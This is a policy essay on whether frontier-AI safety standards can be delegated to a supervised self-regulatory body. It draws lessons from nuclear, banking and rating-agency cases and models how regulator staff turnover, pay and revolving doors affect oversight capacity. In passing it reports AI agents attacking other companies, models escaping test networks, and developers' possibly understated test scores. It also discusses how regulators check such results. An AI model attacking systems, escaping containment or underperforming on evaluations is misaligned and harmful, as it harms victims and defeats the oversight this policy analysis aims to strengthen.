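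According to the National Academies, the US government had traditionally left the organisation and management of nuclear plants mostly to their operators. In the early 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered stricter rules while the industry was organising its own programme, which included operator training. For several years, the NRC relied on the training programme run by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations instead of issuing binding rules. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993.

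The board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) consists entirely of nuclear executives, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Although this seems to leave INPO more open to industry capture than a balanced drafting body with public members and double majorities, in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems. Chief executives hear criticism of their plants in person, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

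Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, an American think tank. Even so, peer pressure was sometimes not enough without government action. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The company's leaders left only after the shutdown and a scathing letter from INPO to the company's board.

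Insurance also makes it hard to leave INPO. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. He also argues that the Price-Anderson Act had created a "suicide pact" by making the operators one another's insurers. Under that law, every operator has to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. But in 1979 they could owe at most $5 million per reactor, compared with roughly $160 million today, so they probably had more to fear from the public turning against nuclear power altogether. One chief executive told his colleagues that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee."

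That quotation comes from *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), which calls INPO a major factor in the industry's improvement. The paper's main evidence is the capacity factor, the electricity plants produce as a share of what they would produce at full power all year. The average for American reactors rose from below 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010.

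The timing of the rise makes INPO's contribution hard to judge. According to federal energy statistics, the capacity factor was about 56% in 1980, 58% in 1985, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. It barely changed in INPO's first five years and rose fastest in the 1990s. Electricity deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners explain part of the later improvement. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), found that these changes were associated with an increase of about 10% in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time shut down. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which are closer to a measure of safety, fell much earlier, from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. INPO worked hard to reduce them, but the NRC was also imposing new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience.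 Every operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

No American reactor has melted down since 1979. In 1985 an NRC commissioner cited an official estimate that there was a 50% chance of another severe accident within twenty years, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, which accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry. If the risk had stayed that high, the chance of going forty years without an accident would have been one in four. The record is encouraging, but luck could account for it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed.

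Other industries have found INPO difficult to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the presidential commission said it might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The commission wanted a body independent of the industry's lobbyists, but the oil companies put theirs inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group.

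### The Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock

Before 2008 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known principles-based regulator in the world. Its eleven principles included a duty to manage risks adequately. It also had thousands of pages of rules, but it left much of the detail to each bank's board rather than to a sector body.

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, raised most of its money from financial markets instead of savers. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their deposits. The government nationalised it the following February. About eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel decided the bank needed only the lightest supervision and extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

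The FSA had also let the bank work out some of its own safety requirements. Under Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, approved banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. The FSA approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007. The bank concluded that it had capital to spare and announced a dividend increase of about 30%, less than two months before the run.

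Internal auditors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) identified four main failings in its supervision of Northern Rock. These included too few staff and a failure to press the bank's managers about the weakness of its business model as markets changed, according to *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008). *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that supervisors had also left key meetings unrecorded. The FSA accepted that its supervision had not been rigorous enough to challenge the bank's board.

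Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, reported that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. This claim suited the FSA, but it may be true, since a supervisor who had asked all the right questions in 2006 might still have accepted the bank's answers. The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation, according to the announcement carried by Mondo Visione. A year later, with the wider crisis under way, Sants said the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

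Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, had already described the underlying problem in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). One of her paradoxes is that principles can build trust between a regulator and firms but work well only if some trust already exists. Another is that principles need enforcement to be credible, but firms that fear harsh punishment will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. She also described a form of principles-based regulation in which outsiders such as trade associations help work out what the principles require, which is close to the arrangement proposed for frontier AI.

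Her analysis suggests that the FSA's main mistake was to trust Northern Rock without checking whether the bank deserved that trust. Canada's bank regulator also called its approach principles-based, and no major Canadian bank failed in 2008, so a principles-based approach alone doesn't explain the collapse. A detailed standard for surviving a freeze in funding might have exposed Northern Rock's weakness, but only if someone had anticipated that danger and tested for it.

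### Credit-rating agencies

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began using the ratings of recognised agencies to set how much capital brokers needed, and other regulators later used ratings in similar ways. The regulators kept their rules but let private companies make the judgements those rules depended on. By 1975 the largest agencies had started to charge the issuers whose bonds they rated, instead of the investors who read the ratings.

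Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Regulators relied on the judgements of credit rating agencies but weren't allowed to correct them, because a law passed that year gave the SEC power to supervise the agencies while forbidding it to regulate their methods.

The change in who paid for ratings provides unusually good evidence about conflicts of interest. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's also charged them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

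The agencies' ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better in the crisis even though issuers paid for those too, so payment by issuers doesn't explain everything. Mortgage securities were newer, and the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. A handful of banks also supplied much of the business and could take it elsewhere. Frontier AI testing would have the same features if a few developers paid for tests of a technology with little history. Congress responded to the ratings failures in 2010 by ordering federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but it let issuers keep paying for them.

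### The Roosevelt Institute's argument and the replies

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, used the history of finance to argue against relying on self-regulation for AI. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight. In the companion piece *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) calls for democratic control of AI that involves workers and civil society.

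The brokers' own history gives this argument some support. In 1994 two economists found that dealers in many of the most traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers' self-regulatory organisation, a predecessor of FINRA, had not stopped them. The SEC censured it in 1996 and made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. The organisation could supervise thousands of brokers day to day, but it was much less willing to confront a practice that enriched its leading members.

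In *Slippery slop*, former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan writes that Meta's self-governance initiatives, which began around 2018, seemed designed to keep the government away, and that jury trials have since revealed that the company concealed evidence of harm to children. Her example is a good argument against letting one company supervise itself, but it is weaker evidence against a body with rivals on its board and a regulator above it.

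Supporters of supervised self-regulation want that difference written into law. Lawfare points out that the main AI developers except xAI already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk but lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. With those added, it would be similar to FINRA. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took more control over the brokers' organisations, and accepts that some of this was justified. That history suggests that a government can start with a weak supervised body and strengthen it later, though investors were exposed to the gaps in regulation in the meantime.

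The most persuasive reply is that public oversight failed in the same crisis. Taylor and Wolak note that the New York Federal Reserve had the power to object when Citigroup built up hidden risks in 2006, but did not use it. Steele therefore needs to compare self-regulation with the public regulators that countries actually have. *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that self-regulation will be one of the main ways of governing American AI in the near term, because federal policy keeps changing and state laws form a patchwork. This is a reason to make self-regulation work as well as possible, but it doesn't show that self-regulation would be enough on its own. Omarova, a law professor who wanted the financial industry to take more responsibility for preventing crises, still insisted on government supervision.

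### What larger studies find

These four cases cannot show how delegation turns out on average. They are famous because three went badly wrong and the fourth is unusually successful, and hundreds of adequate delegations could exist without anyone writing about them. The cases also involve different tasks. Boeing checked its own compliance, Northern Rock managed its own risks, the agencies sold judgements, and only INPO wrote standards for an industry.

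The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme allows a better comparison, because many companies did not join. American companies adopted it after a 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox studied several thousand facilities in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Two 2013 papers by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for differences between members and non-members. They found that membership raised harmful air pollution by about 16% but cut accidents by about two-thirds.

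Perhaps accidents frightened the whole industry while ordinary pollution did not. If so, frontier developers might cooperate on stopping models from escaping their test networks but do little about the everyday misuse of their products. But Responsible Care had no outside inspections in its early years and no real penalties, so it is weak evidence of how a body working under a regulator would perform.

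*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) comes closer to that arrangement. It studied American industrial sites that had promised to look for their own violations of environmental law. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. This is decent evidence that self-regulation needs inspection, though looking for one's own violations is easier than writing a new safety standard. None of these studies estimates the effect of having a sector body write detailed AI standards.

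### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

In *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, Omarova (2011) argues that self-regulation is more likely to emerge and succeed when companies believe that one firm's failure would ruin them all. She doesn't test whether INPO achieved its goals. The cases suggest two further conditions: a regulator that can inspect, and serious consequences for companies that leave.

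| | Does one firm's failure hurt the others? | Can the regulator inspect properly? | Is it costly to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Yes, through public opinion and shared insurance | Yes, with inspectors based at every plant | Yes, mainly because of insurance |
| Boeing | Only a little | In law, but with too few staff | There was no separate body |
| Northern Rock | Yes, if panic spreads | In law, but it rarely looked hard | There was no separate body |
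| Rating agencies | Partly, through lost trust | No, the law protected their methods | Issuers could simply switch agency |
| Frontier AI developers | Partly | Since August 2026 in the EU; not by statute in the UK or federally in the US | Not yet |

Frontier developers share some risks. Lawfare reports that after the US government forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. But when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, its rivals did not have to compensate the victims. A customer who loses confidence in one developer can switch to another, so an accident could help its competitors. Taylor and Wolak observe that governments can abandon nuclear power because there are other ways to make electricity, whereas people see finance as essential. If businesses come to depend on AI, the industry may look more like finance. Victor thinks probably none of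 the escapes so far is enough to inspire serious self-regulation.

The law could create shared liability. In the earlier example, a thorough review cost an extra $30 million and prevented $40 million of harm on average. If five developers agree to split the cost of any incident equally, one that pays for the thorough review saves itself only $8 million, so it has less reason to be careful than if it were liable alone. If all five do the thorough review, each saves $40 million, for a net gain of $10 million. Shared liability therefore helps only if the developers can inspect one another and make the careless ones pay more, which is roughly what INPO's ratings do through insurance.

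Such inspections would be much harder to arrange among AI developers. Nuclear operators mostly served their own regions when they founded INPO, and their regulated revenues limited what they could gain by taking risks. AI developers compete for the same customers and could profit greatly from releasing a model first. Victor recognises that few of them will lend key employees or let rivals see their secrets, so he suggests hiring engineers who are worried about AI safety. He describes Amodei's embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies, as similar to INPO but without the necessary independence.

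Government inspection is also weak for now. Taylor and Wolak put the NRC's annual budget at about $1 billion and its staff at about 4,000, so it had about a hundred times as much money as America's public AI institute has today. The institute's budget would not cover a full test of even one model, though it doesn't need to match the NRC's, since reactors cost a lot to inspect. The EU has stronger powers, but the FAA and the FSA had all the powers they needed and didn't use them well.

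Developers could leave the planned Standards Authority because membership would be voluntary, and Anthropic apparently faced no penalty for withholding a model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Insurers could make membership a condition of cover, as they did for nuclear plants, but the richest developers might choose to go without insurance. A law could require membership. It could also reserve the presumption of conformity for members that followed the body's standards. Losing that presumption would hurt a developer only if the regulator had staff who could tell a weak test from a good one.

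## Keeping technical competence when staff leave the regulator

A regulator that hands over the drafting of standards can lose technical staff. Some will follow the work to the sector body, which needs people who already know how to write a test, and others will leave for the developers, which pay far more.

An official who moves to the sector body keeps working on the same public problem, and the regulator can still read that person's drafts and ask about them. But the regulator may have nobody left who can judge whether the drafts are good. It is likely to lose these staff all at once, when the new body opens and recruits. Staff leave for developers more steadily, year after year, and they know which tests the regulator repeats and what it seldom checks.

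Delegation also gives the regulator's staff less practice at drafting standards. Someone who has tried to choose forty hacking tasks, and seen half of them turn out useless, will probably spot a poor choice faster than someone who has only read other people's lists. Even the officials who stay may therefore get worse at judging drafts.

### What a regulator that drafts nothing still has to do

The regulator must be able to spot a weak draft, repeat a test and question a developer's evidence. A rough staffing estimate can start from five developers that each release three models a year. The figures below are illustrative and cover only the cyber-testing duty.

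A draft standard can look thorough and still be weak, for example if its simulated networks are so odd that no model could take one over. Two hacking specialists, a statistician and a lawyer could probably review the task annex twice a year.

The regulator can check a developer's test result without repeating the whole test. Suppose a developer reports that its model never took over a particular network in 149 attempts. If the true success rate is 8%, the regulator needs 36 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one takeover, because 0.92^36 is just under 0.05. One takeover would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove that the developer had cheated, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time could produce both results. At $10,000 an attempt, the check costs $360,000 for each model, or $5.4 million a year for all fifteen. If each check occupies three people for four weeks, the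 year's checks need about four full-time staff. Another four could maintain the networks and the secure computers.

To question evidence such as a suspiciously low test score, the regulator needs staff who have trained and tested large models themselves. It could assign two people to each developer, so that it wouldn't lose all its knowledge of a company's methods when one person resigned. For five developers, that would take ten people and bring the total to 22. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about twice that many, which was too few for the job.

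### How turnover erodes competence

A simple model shows how quickly departures can reduce the share of experienced staff. Suppose a share q of the staff leaves each year, whatever their length of service, and the regulator replaces them all. Each year's recruits then equal a share q of the headcount, and a fraction e^(−qs) of them is still there after s years. Adding up everyone hired more than t years ago gives e^(−qt) as the share of staff with more than t years' service.

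If a new recruit takes 18 months to become competent, t is 1.5. The table applies the model to three illustrative exit rates. The third column shows how many people the regulator must employ for 22 of them to be competent. The last two columns show the chance of losing a skill within a year if one person has it and if two people have it, assuming the two decide independently whether to leave.

| Yearly exits | Competent share | Staff needed | Skill lost, one holder | Skill lost, two holders |
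|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 28 | 14% | 2% |
| 25% | 69% | 32 | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 55% | 40 | 33% | 11% |

The lowest rate has a precedent at the SEC, where about 15% of attorneys, accountants and examiners left in 2000, near the end of the dot-com boom, according to the US Government Accountability Office. This was more than twice the rate for comparable federal jobs.

Rapid growth also dilutes experience. If headcount grows at a steady rate g, the competent share falls to e^(−(q+g)t). A regulator that doubles in size every year has a g of about 0.69, so even with exits of 15%, only 28% of its staff would have at least 18 months' service. Recruiting people who already know the work, as someone who had tested models at OpenAI might, raises the competent share. If half of all recruits arrive competent, the share at 40% exits rises from 55% to 77%.

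The model probably understates the risk of losing expertise. It treats everyone as equally likely to leave, but developers will make their best offers to the most skilled people. Colleagues also tend to follow one another out, so the chance of losing both holders of a skill is higher than in the last column.

### Pay, headcount and departures

Nguyen and colleagues expect an oversight body's scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and note that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Pay is an obvious reason. Most technical offers at Britain's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*. The top figure, roughly $190,000, combines a base salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base,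 about £21,600, into a pension.

The Wall Street Journal calculated at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards, which came on top of pay, averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That is nearly eight times the institute's top salary. The comparison is a bit unfair because shares in a private company are hard to sell and could lose their value, but it suggests that no plausible government pay scale will match what the leading developers offer.

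The AI Security Institute has still recruited well. In June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to its *About* page. Many of the staff came from the companies it tests, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes alumni of OpenAI and Google working there.

The AI Security Institute's leadership changed a great deal over the following months. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had led a team at OpenAI, gave up her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, so she did not move to a developer or a sector body. By late November the institute's *Careers* page described Geoffrey Irving, who was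 chief scientist in June, as a former chief scientist. The interim director had gone too, and two directors signed de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

In October the AI Security Institute advertised eight jobs. At least four of the notices, including one for research director, were only calls for expressions of interest. So few vacancies could mean the institute was nearly full or hiring had slowed. In the summer the government had announced that it would move responsibility for the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus, and noted that an earlier reorganisation had made it harder to recruit senior staff.

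A regulator can also lose people to overwork. In September the Financial Times reported that several institute staff had gone on sick leave because of stress, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that four other people blamed tight model-testing deadlines. Hiring more staff might fix those deadlines, but raising pay would not.

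America's public AI institute has been less stable. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then picked someone else while he was still completing the formalities, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that his replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. MeriTalk called this the second leadership change in three months and said the director of NIST, the institute's parent body, would run it in the meantime.

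Political decisions can also remove staff who would have stayed. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was preparing in early 2025 to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%. Lawfare argued that dismissing those still on probation would deplete the country's AI expertise. A new institute is especially exposed to cuts to probationary staff because most of its employees are recent recruits.

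Money limits the American institute as much as politics does. The 36-attempt checks alone would use more than half of its roughly $10 million budget. Ordinary federal salaries are also capped at just under $200,000.

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. It has recruited many of the specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay starts at a little over €4,000 a month and is taxed less than most national civil servants' pay. In the Commission's own departments, such contracts normally end after six years. A team employed entirely on these contracts would have to replace at least a sixth of its members each year, even if nobody chose to leave, and at most 75% of the team would have at least 18 months' service.

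None of these reports gives an exit rate to put into the model. The press covers directors' resignations but not an engineer's move to Google. Each body could publish its yearly exits by profession and length of service, which would cost almost nothing and show how close it was to the bottom row of the table.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The revolving door can take experts away from a regulator. It might also lead officials who hope to join a developer to treat it leniently before they leave. Researchers have looked for this leniency in several professions, and their findings differ considerably.

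*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than their colleagues. Their cases tended to produce larger damages and were more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant. However, the study found some signs of leniency among those who worked in Washington.

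Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used thousands of public CVs in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) to track moves between US banking regulators and private employers over about 25 years. More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was strong, and the better educated stayed for shorter spells. Movement in both directions increased when enforcement was intense. The researchers think this is more likely because complicated, strictly enforced rules make people who understand them valuable. If banks had been rewarding regulators for leniency, more of them should have left when enforcement was light. However, the study compared flows of workers across states and did not observe how individual officials treated individual banks.

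The evidence from patents is less comforting. Examiners at the US patent office often move to law firms that file applications for inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have hoped to join, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents also seemed lower in quality, since later patents cited them less often.

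Bien and Prasad (2016) traced 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for drug companies. Bien and Prasad did not examine whether those doctors had treated their future employers more leniently.

The results differ partly because the jobs differ. A law firm that defends companies wants lawyers who can win hard cases, and public court records show who can. An SEC lawyer also does the firm little harm by being tough, because clients pay the firm to fight the charges. A patent examiner deals repeatedly with the same firms, makes thousands of small decisions that few outsiders read, and can do a firm a favour simply by approving its application. The studies also used different methods. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different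 firms, whereas the SEC study mostly compared different lawyers, and the ablest lawyers may have been both tougher and more likely to get private offers.

Work at an AI regulator would resemble both jobs. An inspector who publicly shows that a model can take over a hospital network demonstrates a skill that every developer wants. But deciding not to ask for the logs missing from a safety report is closer to granting a patent, and because there are so few frontier developers, the report probably comes from a possible future employer. A regulator could make the second kind of decision more like the first by recording the reasons for it, having a second official check a random sample, and publishing as much as security allows. This would cost little compared with replacing staff, though nobody has tested it on AI inspectors.

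### Paying more and hiring faster

Higher pay may recover part of its cost by reducing turnover. In the model, a regulator that loses 40% of its staff each year needs 40 people to have 22 competent ones, at a cost of $12 million if each costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads. If it loses only 15% a year, it needs 28 people and could pay each of them almost $130,000 more without spending more overall. This assumes the raise would reduce departures that much, which is optimistic when a developer can offer several times as much.

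There is some evidence that higher pay helps public agencies recruit and keep able staff. Congress let the SEC pay more than ordinary federal salaries from 2002, and turnover fell afterwards, although the end of the dot-com boom had also left fewer private jobs. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi studied a recruitment drive for community development workers in Mexico, in which the government randomly varied the advertised salary between places. A salary a third higher attracted abler applicants who were no less interested in public service, and more of those offered a job accepted it. The work had little in common with testing AI, but the result is some evidence against the worry that high salaries attract only people who care about money.

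Paying each of 100 technical staff an extra £100,000 would cost Britain £10 million a year before pensions and tax, about 15% of the institute's £66 million. The government can afford that. In October it announced a further £120 million for the institute, partly to develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spending all of the new money on hiring at once would risk the dilution that the model predicts.

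Government staffing rules can also make experts hard to recruit and keep, regardless of pay. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the AI Security Institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that name-blind recruitment can make people with unusual skills harder to spot. He praises a trial of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight. Security vetting can take even longer than hiring. According to the institute, the middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. An expert who moves from California could therefore wait years before being allowed to read classified results.

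Money isn't the only thing that attracts AI researchers. In August 2026 Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he chose METR because he thought the stakes were so high. A regulator could compete for such people, particularly if it gave them time for research, but one researcher's choice is weak evidence of how many others would do the same.

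### Secondments and cooling-off periods

A secondment lends an employee to the regulator for a fixed period, and the institute already takes on some people this way. Borrowed staff can cost more than permanent ones. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation calculated that each scientist on loan, mostly from universities, cost the foundation about $36,000 more a year than a federal employee.

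The main drawback of secondments is that they are short. If everyone came for two years, only a quarter of the staff at any moment would have served more than 18 months. Secondments therefore suit people who already know how to test models, and many of those people work for developers. A developer's employee could help build tools or explain how models behave, but should not judge evidence from their employer or a rival. Academics usually have fewer conflicts of interest.

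A cooling-off period is meant to keep officials from joining the firms they regulated for some time after they leave. It needs to last until their knowledge is out of date, which might take a year for hacking tests. At the 15% exit rate, about four people a year would leave the 28-person regulator, and paying each year's leavers through the cooling-off period would cost the state roughly $1.2 million. An unpaid ban would move that cost to the employees and put off recruits who plan to return to industry. The model shows why losing these recruits could be expensive, since they are the most likely to arrive already competent.

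*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found indirect evidence that officials take post-employment bans seriously. US rules restrict what federal employees may do for a year after leaving if their salary exceeds a certain level, and payroll records showed suspiciously many salaries just below it. In the agencies where outside jobs were most tempting, about a third of regulators seemed to give up some pay to avoid the restrictions. Those regulators also issued fewer rules, with lower costs for industry. The bans evidently reduce the value of leaving, but a salary threshold lets the officials most interested in leaving avoid them. A ban for AI inspectors should therefore depend on which companies they had inspected rather than on their salary.

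A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. A former inspector could join a developer immediately but, for two years, could not deal with the regulator or with any test it had set. This would hurt recruitment less than a full ban, though nobody outside the company could easily check whether it was following the rule.

### Evaluators inside developers

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators its chief executive proposed. A regulator could also embed its own staff. Placing the ten people who question evidence inside the five developers would require no extra salaries, but the regulator would have to pay for travel and security, and would probably lose some of those employees' loyalty.

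Bank supervision provides evidence for and against on-site supervision. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues) studied inspections at Portuguese banks in which officials checked the loan records themselves. After an inspection, banks were about 20% less likely to refinance companies that could not repay their loans. But these visits were temporary, while the New York Federal Reserve kept teams at large banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision before the financial crisis, including the work of these teams, and found too much deference to banks. One person he interviewed said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

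Rotating the evaluators reduces this danger but loses some of their knowledge of each company. If an experienced evaluator needs six months to learn a new company's systems, one who moves every two years spends a quarter of the time learning. Moving one member of each pair at a time would at least leave someone who knew the company. The regulator should also pay the evaluators and decide their promotions, to avoid the arrangement at Boeing, where employees who acted for the aviation regulator answered to Boeing managers.

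Embedded staff would see the experiments that weren't in the final report, which would help them tell whether a model did poorly because it lacked the ability or because the testers made too little effort. But developers would also find these staff the easiest to recruit.

### Sharing one technical institute

Several regulators could share one team of experts instead of competing for them. In its 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute suggested that other regulators could use the British institute's tools, staff and access to models. It also noted that the government had set aside £10 million to build up existing regulators' AI skills, compared with £400 million for the British institute until the end of the decade. Some sharing already happens, since Wallich says training he helped develop at the British institute has reached over 400 civil servants.

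Countries could also share expertise. If ten governments each needed the 28-person team, they would have to find 280 specialists, whereas one institute could run most tests once for all ten. 10 Downing Street says that the prime minister is opening the UK institute's expertise to other countries. Unless those countries send money or people in return, this will add to the workload of an already strained staff. The European Medicines Agency is a useful precedent, because it relies on several thousand experts from national agencies to assess medicines, while each country keeps some expertise of its own.

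If regulators share one institute and it overlooks a kind of attack, they all overlook it, and a wave of resignations in London would hurt them all. Each regulator therefore needs its own small team, perhaps the four people who read drafts and the ten who question evidence. Sharing would then mainly save the expense of the eight people who repeat tests and most of the computing costs.

The Tony Blair Institute wanted the British institute's independence written into law. It cited Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was meant to become independent but never did, and said this had made the centre less effective.

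### Contractors and AI tools

Contracted experts cost more per day than employees, but they don't need a permanent post and can supply rare skills, such as virology, for a few weeks. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including work on cyberattacks and on models that escape control. The regulator still has to employ people who can write the contracts and tell good work from bad. Many of the best firms will also want developers as clients, which is a potential conflict of interest.

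Who chooses and pays the contractors strongly affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with several hundred factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. A hacking test is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, but the method would transfer quite well. A regulator could collect a fee from developers, assign the testers itself and repeat 36 attempts on one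 network.

AI tools could take over some of the reading. A full network test produces 2,384 recorded attempts per model, or 35,760 a year for fifteen models. At half an hour each, reading them all would occupy about eleven people, half of the competent staff in the estimate. If software read everything and people checked 5% of the records, the human work would fall to about half a full-time job. Investigations also need this kind of reading. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, analysed over 1,300 agent transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express. The institute already publishes Inspect, a free set of testing tools that other regulators could build on.

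The companies under inspection will often own the best models for this work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tended to rate their own writing above other models', and that models better at recognising their own writing favoured it more strongly. Those were older models, but a regulator should still avoid using a developer's model to judge that developer's tests. Running an open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would keep the results secret and prevent a company from changing the tool without notice, though the model might miss more problems.

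Whichever model it uses, the regulator can easily measure what the software misses by planting records of known takeovers and counting how many it finds. Specialists need to create these records and keep making new ones, because software that catches older attacks may not recognise newer ones. They also need to keep reading some ordinary records themselves, or they will lose the ability to notice what the software has missed.
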